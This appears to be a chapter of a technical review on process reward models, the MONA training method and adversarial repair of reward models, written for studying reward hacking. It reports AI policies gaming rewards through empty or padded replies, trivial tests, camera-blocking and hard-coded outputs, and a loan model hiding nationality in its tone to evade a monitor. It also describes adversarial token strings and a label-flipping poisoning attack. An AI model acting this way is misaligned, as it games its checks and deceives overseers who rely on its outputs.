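Marking steps by hand is expensive, and later researchers have mostly looked for cheaper labels. Math-Shepherd, a method from 2023, has a model finish the solution several times from a given step. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes this approach as estimating the step's quality by the share of continuations that reach the correct answer. If six of eight continuations succeed after step 3 but only one of eight after step 4, step 4 probably contains a mistake. The method needs an answer key and a lot of computing, since labelling a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step means generating 80 continuations. OmegaPRM, a later method, uses a tree search to label on a larger scale.

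The resulting label measures something different from the step's correctness, since a model may recover from a wrong step and still reach the answer, or fail after a correct step because the rest is hard. These labels also depend entirely on final answers, so they make an outcome reward finer-grained without adding anyone's judgement of the reasoning.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) compares PRMs on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The score combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions, with a maximum of 100.

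| Model | Source of step labels | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Math-Shepherd | Continuations | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRM800K | People | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Continuations and a stronger model | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | None | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Fan and colleagues' method | None, final verdicts only | 85.2 |
| o1-mini | None | 87.9 |

The first two models share a base model, and the one trained on human labels scored almost twice as high, though their training data also differed. The highest score came from o1-mini, a general reasoning model OpenAI released in 2024, which Fan and colleagues only prompted to act as a judge. Reasoning ability now seems to matter at least as much as having step labels.

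Fan and colleagues' own method builds on the same effect that surprised Uesato and colleagues. Their model reads a solution, reasons about it in writing, labels each step and predicts whether the final answer is right. It receives a reward of 1 if that prediction is correct and 0 otherwise, so the step labels never affect the reward directly. Training on 3,200 solutions nevertheless raised the score from 60.3 to 85.2, presumably because checking the steps carefully leads to better predictions.

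They also derived a condition for when this should work. Measured in bits,

information about the steps in the written reasoning ≥ A − B − C

where A is the uncertainty about the outcome before the model reasons, B is the uncertainty that corresponds to its rate of wrong verdicts, and C is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if all the correct step labels were known. If A is 1, the model gets 5% of its verdicts wrong (so B is 0.29) and C is 0.1, the reasoning must contain at least 0.61 bits about the steps. If C is 0.8, the bound falls below zero and guarantees nothing. C is small in mathematics, where sound steps nearly always give a right answer. It is probably large for advice, where sound steps may displease the user. On tasks in which agents use tools, the same training raised average accuracy at finding the first error by only 2.5 to 5.4 points.

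Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, also trained a PRM without an answer key. They insert a plus sign after each step provisionally treated as correct and a minus sign after the supposed first mistake, then measure the probability a language model assigns to those signs. The PRM learns to place the first mistake where this probability is high across a whole batch of solutions. It was up to 15 percentage points more accurate at finding first mistakes than the same language model judging one solution at a time, and it was competitive with PRMs trained on human labels at selecting answers. The method relies on judgements the language model can already make, so the PRM will probably miss the same kinds of mistakes as that model.

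Formal proof checkers can label steps without human or model judgment, so a rater's preference for confident prose can't affect the labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses the checker Lean to label steps in mathematical proofs, then trains a verifier that reads only ordinary language. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned judge with programmed checks on each step, on the grounds that policies can game a PRM like any other learned reward.

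Few other tasks have anything comparable to Lean. *PRO-Step* (2026) notes that research on PRMs still concentrates on formal reasoning, and extends PRMs to systems that look up documents before answering. Its PRM writes a rationale before it labels a step, and must check that the reasoning is valid and that the retrieved passage supports it. The tenant's question needs this kind of check because the reply depends on what clause 14 contains. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, lists PRMs for agents that work through long tasks. Some score an action's promise and progress, and others grade software work against a rubric. It is often unclear whether one action in such a task was correct, so developers tend to estimate this from the eventual result.

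### When steps and results favour different actions

Adding step rewards can change which behaviour earns the most reward. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that training on step rewards leads to the best final outcome only if they rank the available actions suitably. If an action that is worse for the outcome earns more step reward, the policy will learn it. This can easily happen when the score depends only on the latest step and not on earlier evidence. For example, a repeated search may look sensible in isolation even though it adds nothing.

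One known remedy is *potential-based shaping*, in which the developer assigns a value to every situation and rewards each step by the change in that value. Over a whole task, these changes add up to the last value minus the first. If the final value is fixed, the policy therefore can't collect extra reward by taking detours, and the actions that were best for the outcome remain best.

That is an advantage only if the outcome measure is sound. If the outcome is a hurried rater's approval of the polished wrong reply, shaping preserves the incentive to write it. Because of this problem, approval-based process rewards are designed to allow a different ranking of actions from the one based on measured outcomes.

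### Approval in place of consequences

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) present the research organisation Ought's case for process-based systems. An outcome-based system learns whatever raises a measure of final results, while a process-based system is built from steps that people understand and supervise individually. They compare the process-based approach to the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan. The engineers could not have chosen the design by launching thousands of telescopes and keeping the one that did best.

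One of the paper's examples is an adviser for business decisions. Developers could train it on profits, which rewards decisions that look good in hindsight. Or they could reward decisions that look good in advance to a supervisor who has the time and tools to examine them. The second method also works for questions such as the effects of a policy over decades, where outcome data would arrive too late. It also gives the system no outcome measure to game, because none is used in training. The paper acknowledges that there will be strong pressure to train on outcomes anyway, because training a whole system on a metric can nearly always improve that metric.

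Uesato and colleagues add a more specific reason. An assistant trained on a user's total satisfaction could gradually steer the user towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If the reward for each action depends only on the user's judgement of that action, a later change in the user's preferences doesn't increase that reward.

Byrnes's *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* separates two versions of process-based supervision. He reads Stuhlmüller and Byun as relying on limits to how much work the AI does unobserved. In Holden Karnofsky's version, an AI might think unobserved for five hours before suggesting an email. That version relies instead on developers never passing a training signal back through real actions and their consequences.

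### How MONA works

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this into a training method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest value of

reward now + expected later rewards

whereas MONA favours the action with the highest value of

reward now + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The policy can therefore learn long plans, but only to the extent that the overseer sees how each step helps. The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which the policy needs at least two steps to get the high reward.

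Suppose a model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program, earning a reward for good tests and another for passing them. (The numbers are invented.)

| Tests | Reward for tests | Later reward for program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Trivial | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Ordinary training compares the totals, which pushes the model towards trivial tests, while MONA pushes it towards thorough ones by comparing only the first column of rewards. This works even if the overseer doesn't discover the trick, as long as the trick's first step looks slightly worse than honest work.

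Farquhar and colleagues proved that ordinary training can give an agent an incentive to influence any later state or reward, while MONA gives it an incentive to increase only the current reward and approval. Under MONA, the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the action itself.

### Three tests of MONA

The researchers built three environments where a multi-step hack was possible. They used the same rewards for ordinary training and MONA, and varied only whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

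In the first environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests and then programs. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests. Lindner, one of the researchers, described a typical case in an interview (Filan, 2025, *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*). The test gives the program an empty list and expects zero, and the program then returns zero whatever the input. The measured reward was high, but the programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA model had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

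In the second environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash reviewed invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, while a monitor checked the text, and then made its decision from the rewritten text alone. The researchers set up the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in its tone. It praised a Welsh applicant's "very low debt-to-income ratio", but when the researchers changed only the nationality to English, it stressed that the same figures left "very little disposable income". The monitor almost never objected. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

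The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information. They think the original model was already disinclined to mention nationality, so during training it learned to hide the information first. The monitor therefore did not cause the concealment.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both boxes in and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports final rates taken from the original project's published data. With ordinary training, the agent hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases and did the intended task in 7.7%. With MONA, the rates were 0.0% and 99.9%.

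All three environments are artificial. In the programming task, the researchers told Gemini that it was a "bad programmer" so that it had room to improve. The overseer in that task was a language model instructed to judge only whether the tests were correct. Lindner thinks that it also favoured thorough tests, and that this is probably the main reason the MONA model wrote them. If trivial and thorough tests had earned the same reward, MONA would not have encouraged either kind. But ordinary training used the same overseer and still produced the hack.

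### Where the approval comes from

MONA stops working if the approval depends on the actual outcome. Farquhar and colleagues showed this with the loan task. They had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and used its success as the approval, instead of asking an overseer about the rewritten application. The policy soon learned to signal nationality through tone again, because the frozen copy picked up the signal.

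Math-Shepherd's step labels have the same weakness, since they also come from letting a model continue from each step and checking the result. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such labels as a source of approval. A developer could therefore train a policy on step rewards and still be rewarding results without realising it.

They generally recommend that the overseer predict how useful an action will be without seeing what follows. Approving only actions that would help the overseer carry out their own plan is safer but more restrictive. Handing the prediction to someone more capable is riskier. In a prediction market, for example, traders might notice the hidden nationality, expect a high score and bid up the approval without telling anyone why.

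Heath tested approval given by a learned model, which any practical system would probably need. He trained one classifier to recognise intended behaviour in Camera Dropbox and another to recognise hacking, and used the difference between their outputs as the approval. In the best run, the agent never hacked the reward, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it may have learned too little to hack the reward. The second classifier also needs examples of the hack, but MONA is meant to prevent hacks that nobody has recognised.

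### What MONA costs and what it leaves alone

A policy trained with MONA will usually earn less measured reward than one trained normally. Some of the lost reward comes from hacks, but some would have come from good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues mention AlphaGo's "Move 37" against Lee Sedol in 2016, which experts first took for a blunder and an overseer would probably not have approved. Developers can loosen MONA's restriction by counting rewards from the next few steps. In Camera Dropbox this tended to improve performance when the approval was noisy, but counting more steps also made the hack more likely.

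The researchers considered the method unnecessary for the systems of early 2025, whose hacks developers could still find and patch. Byrnes expects the method to make advanced systems much less useful. He compares the AI to an employee who believes the world will end as soon as each email is sent and cares only how that email will look to the boss. Such an employee has no reason to do anything useful that the boss can't appreciate immediately.

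The overseer's foresight can also be wrong. Filan raised an objection by Richard Ngo, who imagined an AI writing a book one paragraph at a time. The overseer reads the first paragraph, pictures a successful book and approves, without realising that the book will be propaganda. The AI receives no later reward, but the approval has already rewarded the first step of a bad plan.

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into a single step. In the programming task, the model occasionally wrote code that recognised each test input and returned the expected output. The researchers discouraged this by penalising long programs. They hope single-step hacks are easier to detect, and advise developers to make steps no larger than an overseer can judge accurately.

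Sycophancy is a single-step hack too, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. A chatbot's reply is normally one action, and in ordinary RLHF a rater already judges each reply by itself, so there is often no later reward to cut off. The hurried rater in the tenant example would still approve the polished wrong reply under MONA. Byrnes expects that an AI trained on approval would learn to justify its proposals more and more elaborately, and would eventually mislead its auditors where they can't check.

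## Can a reward for steps be gamed as well?

A process reward model (PRM) learns from labels, as other reward models do, so a policy may learn to exploit the PRM's mistakes. Lightman and colleagues never trained a policy against their PRM. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested two public PRMs under increasing pressure. The researchers edited finished solutions, then searched for strings of text that raise the score, and finally trained a policy on the scores.

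Skywork-o1-Open-PRM estimates after each step how likely the solution is to succeed, so the researchers used its last score as the score for the whole solution. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM looks for the first mistake, so they used its lowest score.

### Edits to finished solutions

GPT-4o edited solutions from ProcessBench in eight ways. Some edits changed only the wording, while others broke the reasoning or separated the solution from its question. The table shows the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the 7-billion-parameter version of each PRM.

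| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added to the reasoning | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question replaced by an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |

Both PRMs were insensitive to changes of wording, as they should be. They were much less dependable when the solution no longer made sense. A calculation of how far Jeff walks to work does not answer a question about the length of a rope, yet swapping questions in this way lowered scores by only 0.32 and 0.20 on average. Some solutions may have scored low to begin with, which would limit how far their scores could fall. The paper's text describes Skywork as reliable on swapped questions, which is hard to reconcile with its average drop of 0.20.

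For the second test, Tiwari and colleagues used the PRMs' gradients to find tokens that raise the score of flawed solutions. A string of 100 tokens raised the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model's average score on eight such solutions from 0.24 to 0.95. The same string raised its score on eight new solutions from 0.31 to 0.92. On new solutions, the larger Skywork model's score rose by only 0.06 and Qwen's fell by 0.04. The researchers attribute Qwen's resistance to its use of the lowest step score, since raising one step's score doesn't help if another stays low.

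### Training a policy on the scores

The researchers then used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. With the small Skywork model as the reward, the policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions, and its score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%.

When a policy was trained against Qwen, its score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and its accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistake, so a model that detects the first mistake has nothing to penalise. Qwen's resistance to the token search did not predict how quickly a policy would learn to exploit it, because the search could only add text to a flawed solution, whereas a policy can leave the solution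 out.

To find out how much of the Skywork gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had the trained policy solve AIME 2025 problems, then reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics. If the extra reward had come from better reasoning, the score should have stayed the same.

| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training | 0.641 |
| Policy after training, reworded | 0.472 |

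Training raised the score by 0.641 − 0.246 = 0.395, and rewording removed 0.641 − 0.472 = 0.169 of that. Style therefore accounts for 0.169 / 0.395, or 43%, of the gain. The other 57% survived rewording, but it isn't necessarily an improvement in reasoning, because rewording preserves mistaken arguments as well as sound ones. The researchers show no reworded solutions from the untrained policy, so rewording itself may have caused a little of the drop.

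Rewording ordinary solutions had lowered the larger Skywork model's score by only 0.02. The two results come from models of different sizes, but they suggest that a PRM whose scores barely change when ordinary text is reworded can still give higher scores to some phrasing that emerges only during training.

The experiment made failure likely because a policy this small can solve hardly any AIME problems, which left the PRMs almost no correct solutions to reinforce. Two PRMs are also too few to show how common the weakness is. Work with easier problems and stronger policies gives a fairer test and explains why the two exploits looked so different.

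### What sums and minimums reward

A policy trained on step scores responds to the rule that combines them. Consider three replies to one problem, with invented scores:

| Reply | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete solution | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.9 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| Same solution, with the question restated four times | As above, plus four scores of 0.9 | 7.0 | 0.7 |
| Opening sentence only | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

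If the reward is the sum of the step scores, each extra step with a positive score raises it, which encourages padding. If the reward is instead the lowest step score, an extra step can only lower it or leave it unchanged. That removes the incentive to pad, but it also means that solving the problem adds no reward, so the safest reply makes no claim that could be wrong. Multiplying scores between 0 and 1 creates the same incentive.

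Reinforcement learning usually credits a step with its own reward plus all the rewards that follow. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) studied this choice with a process reward model (PRM) trained on PRM800K, OpenAI's set of human step labels. In one training example from the paper, the policy wrote three planning steps and six solution steps, and the PRM rightly gave most of the solution steps negative scores. Summing the rewards from each step onwards gave the planning steps credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and gave every solution step a negative credit. The update therefore made the policy more likely to write planning steps and less likely to write solution steps.

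Their alternative gives the worst score in the reply to every step up to and including the worst one, and zero to the steps after it. In practice they use a smoothed version, which multiplies each score by a weight that grows as the score falls:

weight of step i = exp(−rᵢ / T) / sum of exp(−rⱼ / T) over all steps

As T approaches zero, all the weight goes to the worst step. In the same example, the smoothed rule made all nine steps less likely, especially the first wrong one.

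When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 problems using summed rewards, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the average score on five mathematics tests was around 30, down from the starting model's 39.5. When they used the minimum instead, the best saved version scored 49.3, compared with 48.3 for training on verified final answers alone. PRM-based training also reached a given accuracy in about 30% of the training steps that final-answer training needed.

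But the policy trained on the minimum also found an exploit at step 270. The PRM's reward rose while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. In this kind of exploit, the policy writes "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. A polite phrase contains no error, and the PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so the score doesn't depend on whether anything follows.

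The way an algorithm compares replies can create another exploit. When the researchers used a baseline built from the average reward per step, replies with more steps were penalised even when their total process reward was equal. The policy responded by putting all its work in a single, very long step, which defeats the purpose of checking the work in pieces.

### Whether a few verified answers are enough

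Cheng and colleagues also mixed the two kinds of reward. About 800 of the 8,000 problems came with a correct answer, and a program added a reward of 1 when the policy reached it. With the minimum rule, training stayed stable and produced their best model, with an average of 53.3. The summed version still collapsed at step 25, even with the mixture.

The advantage in accuracy is less certain than the advantage in stability. Almost all of it came from one test, AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0 without verified answers to 82.5 with them. The average on the other four tests rose from 45.4 to 46.0. The training records, *Logs of PURE*, give overall averages of 48.3 with 80 verified answers, 53.3 with 800 and 50.9 with 8,000, so adding more did not steadily raise the average. But with all 8,000, even the summed version trained stably.

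Gadetsky and colleagues, who trained a PRM without human step labels, found the mixture much less protective. They used the same code and the minimum rule to train three policies, with three runs for each choice of reward. All three policies learned to exploit a comparison PRM, which the researchers had trained on the human labels in PRM800K, even with verified answers for 10% of the problems. In one run, the exploit appeared earlier with verified answers than without them. The researchers suggest that using more verified answers, or giving them more weight, might help. The two studies built their PRMs on different language models, which may explain the disagreement, but a developer can't count on 10% being enough.

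Their PRM trained without human labels took longer to exploit. Two mathematics policies completed all 532 rounds of training against it without signs of hacking, and the smaller one scored about 4 percentage points higher than with training on verified answers. But a general-purpose policy, Qwen2.5-7B, exploited it after about 100 rounds, compared with about 30 for the PRM trained on human labels.

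The two PRMs also led that policy to different exploits. With the PRM based on human labels, it wrote empty or nearly empty replies. Such replies earned a reward of around 0.65 in later runs. With the other, it wrote one correct step and stopped. Asked for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, it explained only that 2n − 7 must equal 3 or −3, and received a reward of 0.99.

These exploits need different fixes. No annotator would accept an empty reply as a solution, so its high score is a flaw in the reward model that correct labels could help remove. The opening step about 2n − 7 is correct, so relabelling it wouldn't change anything. The labels record only whether a step is right, but the developers also want the problem solved.

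To find the source of the difference, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third PRM with the ordinary supervised method, but used labels from their unsupervised PRM instead of human labels. With this PRM, the policy no longer gave empty replies but wrote its whole solution as one long step. The form of the exploit therefore seems to depend more on the pattern of labels than on the training method, although the comparison used only one policy model.

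### Padding in critiques and explanations

Padding also appears when the steps are reasons instead of calculations. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained AI judges to critique two answers before choosing between them. Rewarding only the choice was unsatisfactory because a judge can guess right half the time. Even strong models often chose correctly for poor reasons. About 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices came with a flawed critique.

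The researchers therefore added a reward for critiques that matched one written by a person. They first measured what share of the human's points the judge mentioned, and the judge learned to write many points to try to cover them all. They then switched to a measure that also penalises irrelevant points. Later in training, the judge began to repeat the same critique, which raised the process reward while its choices became less accurate. The researchers then instructed the model that compares critiques to check first for repeated arguments.

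*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this kind of padding in a task where the true reward could be computed exactly. A program allows or blocks a request, such as an AI agent's request to use a tool, and the policy has to explain which facts determined the decision. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of facts, so another program can work out which facts mattered.

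A 4-billion-parameter policy was trained on a flawed score that checked only whether the cited facts were enough to determine the decision, so citing irrelevant facts never lowered it. This score reached 0.94, while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. In one late example, the policy cited eight facts although only three determined the decision. Training on the exact score raised the true score to 0.87 on average in two runs. Rewarding reasons can therefore teach a policy to give better ones when the reward is accurate.

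### Why DeepSeek did without a process reward model

DeepSeek tried a PRM early in developing its R1 model and abandoned it. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's decisions, lists the reasons. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek also concluded that a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and requires a system for retraining the reward model.

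DeepSeek had similar trouble with learned rewards for whole replies. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the policy exploited the helpfulness reward model, and that this can harm performance on complex reasoning tasks.

"Inevitably" now looks a little too strong. Two of the policies trained by Gadetsky and colleagues finished without hacking, though they might have started with longer training. The objections about defining and judging steps have held up better, since most of the successful results still come from mathematics.

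### Limiting when step rewards count

Several later methods keep the PRM but restrict its influence. The most direct rule is to pay for good steps only when the result is right. Wang and colleagues used it for their AI judges:

reward = 0 if the choice is wrong
reward = 1 + λ × process reward if the choice is right

A reply in the wrong format earns −1. A good critique earns no bonus if the choice is wrong, and with λ no greater than 1, it can at most double the reward for a right choice. Removing the restriction to right choices lowered the judge's average accuracy on seven tests from 63.4% to 62.8%, while removing the process reward entirely lowered it to 61.6%. (The paper gives the first average as 64.8%, which doesn't match its seven individual scores.) The restriction therefore helped only modestly, and it leaves some incentive to pad, since a repetitive critique can still earn the bonus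 when the choice is right.

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses nearly the opposite rule. GRPO learns by comparing several answers to the same problem, so it learns nothing from the verifier when all of them are wrong. A policy with a 5% chance of solving a problem will fail all eight attempts 66% of the time. VeriGate uses the PRM only when every attempt fails. If some attempts succeed and others fail, the verifier alone determines the reward, so a wrong answer gains nothing from steps that merely look good.

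The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. The "gate" is the restriction to problems on which every attempt failed.

| Reward | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier only | 24.8% | – |
| Product of step scores | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step credits | 21.7% | 27.8% |

The gate prevented most of the damage, even with the crude product of step scores. The gain over ordinary training was much smaller, at 3 percentage points, and about 70% of it came from a single test. An improved version of GRPO without a PRM reached 26.6%. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, VeriGate raised the average from 42.0% to 43.6%.

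In VeriGate, each step's credit is the sum of its own score and all later scores, the form that caused trouble for Cheng and colleagues. Agrawal and colleagues standardise the credits for each problem, as GRPO does with scores, and prove that a habit then has no effect on training if it adds the same amount to every credit or multiplies them all by the same factor. Padding changes credits unevenly, so the proof doesn't cover it. Suppose every step scores 0.9 in two replies, one with three steps and the other with six. The first step gets a credit of 2.7 in the shorter reply and 5.4 in the longer one, and the longer reply's first step still has the higher credit after standardising.

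The gate limits how often this can matter, but the PRM still has a large role on hard problems. The small policy failed every attempt on 45.6% of the problems in the MATH dataset before training, and on 39.9% after one pass through the data. On these problems, a policy could learn to raise its PRM score without getting any closer to an answer.

A verifier can be wrong as well. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that the average reward can rise while correctness falls, if training makes the policy produce more of the errors that the verifier accepts. Cheng and colleagues saw this happen suddenly in a run with doubled process rewards. The policy began to write long, repetitive solutions that ended in the right answer, the verifier accepted them, and training collapsed within five steps. Giving no reward to solutions that a repetition detector flagged helped little, because the policy began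 producing forms of repetition that the detector missed.

### Where no verifier exists

None of these gates would work for the tenant who asked about her notice period unless someone had already read the lease and recorded the answer. If a developer rewarded the chatbot for each accurate statement about the lease, it could quote ten irrelevant clauses when the rewards were summed, or quote one clause correctly and never state the notice period when only the lowest reward counted. Using raters' overall preferences as the verifier would bring back the hurried rater's mistakes. The restriction that Wang and colleagues place on critiques has the same weakness, because the "right" choice there is the one people preferred.

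Developers can still test a step reward before training on it. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote explanations with known faults, such as padding or missing reasons, and counted how often each flawed score rated the worse of two explanations higher. The score that ignored irrelevant facts did so 21% of the time. A score that checked only the decision did so 50% of the time, no better than chance, and the policy learned almost nothing from training on it, because nearly every explanation named the right decision. Flawed scores that mostly ranked the explanations correctly, including an AI judge, did no harm. The test predicted the kind of failure better than its size, which varied between replications. For open-ended advice, somebody would also have to think of the faults in advance and judge which reply was worse.

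A second PRM that is not used in training can help to reveal an exploit. Agrawal and colleagues trained one policy on the product of Qwen's step scores and another with VeriGate, using hard problems. Qwen's PRM gave the first policy 0.51 and the second 0.20, but an independent PRM, Math-Shepherd, gave them 0.03 and 0.14. The reversal suggests that the first policy had learned to write steps that Qwen's PRM in particular scores highly. It is weaker evidence that VeriGate improved the reasoning, since both policies were right less than 2% of the time, and two PRMs with similar training data could easily miss the same errors.

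Researchers have found that penalising signs of bad intent in a model's written reasoning can hide misbehaviour instead of removing it.

A reward model can also become less accurate simply because the policy changes. Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict how well a judge's critique would match a human one, so that they could reward critiques on examples that had no human critique. The model's accuracy declined as the judge's critiques changed during training, unless they kept updating it on the judge's latest critiques, scored against the human ones. They caution that the method may not work for fully open-ended tasks, which lack the human critiques it depends on.

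## How does adversarial relabelling repair a reward model?

When a policy earns high scores for empty replies, developers can add those replies to the reward model's training data, labelled as worse than real solutions. Adversarial relabelling applies this fix systematically. Developers search for outputs that the reward model overrates, get a better label for each one, add the new pairs to the training data and retrain the model. They then repeat the process with the retrained model.

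A *label-flipping attack* also changes labels, but it does so to corrupt the reward model. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) describes one in which a training platform secretly selects a customer's comparisons on a chosen topic, such as hate speech, and swaps the preferred and rejected responses. Relabelling helps only if the new labels are more accurate than the scores they correct.

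### How many pairs to add

Suppose raters compared 100 pairs of equally good answers, one of which was always a standard deviation longer than the other, and the longer answer won 62 times. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the weight that best fits these labels is the logarithm of the odds:

weight on length = ln(wins of the longer answer / its losses) = ln(62 / 38) = 0.49

This is almost the same bias as in the earlier worked example, where a weight of *w* on length limited the gain in true reward to 1/(2w²). The developers now search for padded answers that the reward model scores above shorter ones, and a careful labeller marks the padded answer as worse in each pair.

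| Pairs added | Longer answer's wins and losses | Weight on length | Largest gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 and 38 | 0.49 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 62 and 50 | 0.22 | 10.8 |
| 24 | 62 and 62 | 0 | No limit |
| 50 | 62 and 88 | −0.35 | 4.1 |

Adding 24 pairs removes the reward model's length bias. Adding 50 makes the reward model favour short answers, so the policy learns to be too brief. The policy can still do better than before the repair, because the new bias (−0.35) is closer to zero than the original (0.49).

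The right number of pairs depends on the size of the original dataset. If the longer answer had won 6,200 of 10,000 comparisons, the developers would need 2,400 pairs to cancel the bias. A neural reward model also has no single weight for length that they could check, so they have to test for overcorrection.

Ties are safer because they never push the weight below zero, however many the developers add, but they reduce it more slowly. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss, so adding 24 ties to the original labels gives a weight of ln(74/50) = 0.39, and adding 200 gives 0.16.

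### Training an adversary to find the pairs

The simplest way to find answers that the reward model overrates is to sample from the policy itself. Training has already pushed the policy towards high scores, so it tends to produce such answers. In *iterated RLHF*, people compare the current policy's answers, and developers retrain the reward model on these new labels before continuing. OpenAI used a more selective version when it chose convincing wrong solutions for step labelling. The drawback is that the policy first has to learn an exploit, and people then have to notice it.

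Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, searched for exploits directly. They trace the idea to a 2016 proposal to look for outputs on which a reward model and human annotators disagree, which they consider expensive because it needs so much human labelling. Their method, Adv-RM, replaces the annotators with a second reward model. An adversary, which is itself a language model, learns by reinforcement learning to maximise

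target's score − λ × second model's score

The adversary earns this reward only if the target scores its answer above the average for ordinary answers to the same prompt. The researchers set λ to around 10 so that the adversary looks for answers the second model scores very low.

In the tenant example, the target gave 3 points to the string of clause numbers and 2 to the polished wrong reply. Suppose a second reward model, trained on the same labels in a different order, gives them −1 and 2. With λ at 10, the adversary earns 3 + 10 = 13 for the clause numbers and 2 − 20 = −18 for the polished reply. It will learn to write strings of clause numbers, which only the target scores highly, and to avoid the polished reply, which both models score highly because they learned the same mistake from the raters.

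Disagreement between the two models is a useful sign of a bad answer only when it is large. In a simulation with a known true reward, disagreement was almost uncorrelated with the quality of ordinary answers (−0.05) but had a strong negative correlation with the quality of the adversary's answers (−0.70). Bukharin and colleagues therefore kept only outputs with unusually large disagreement. They paired each one with an ordinary answer that scored above average and labelled the ordinary answer as the winner.

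They tested the adversary on three leading public reward models and asked four annotators to compare 50 pairs for each method of attack. An AI judge, Llama 405B, also compared pairs from the same attacks. The table shows how often the annotators and the judge agreed that the adversary's answer was worse.

| Reward model | What it overrated | People | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Answers that repeat the prompt | 100% | 99% |
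| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Gibberish in the middle of a long answer | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Answers without punctuation | 79% | 82% |

The automatic labels were therefore mostly right, but up to a fifth may be wrong or doubtful. Replacing the rule with an AI judge would not reliably help, because Llama 405B missed most of the faults that people saw in the second model's pairs.

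To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 adversarial pairs to its original data, retrained it from scratch and ran the adversary again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Using more than about 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse, possibly because the adversary's outputs were so alike that the reward model overfitted to them.

On human preference data, a policy trained against the repaired reward model kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as one trained normally. In the simulation, however, the repair made the best policy only slightly better. The repair therefore mainly gives developers more room for error in deciding when to stop training. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, three times as many as ordinary RLHF.

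### Building pairs with a known label

Developers can also build pairs so that they know the correct label in advance. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) did this by using answers from other prompts. If the prompt is the tenant's question, any answer about her lease is labelled better than an answer about cooking pasta, however long or well formatted the pasta answer is, and two pasta answers are labelled a tie. A reward model can't fit these labels by counting words.

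The method raised a reward model's accuracy from 80.6% to 84.2% on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model picks the better of two answers. A policy trained with the improved reward model won 52.5% of comparisons on a chatbot test that corrects for length, up from 33.5%. But the original labels stay in the training data, so the reward model could learn to ignore length in irrelevant answers while still rewarding it in relevant ones.

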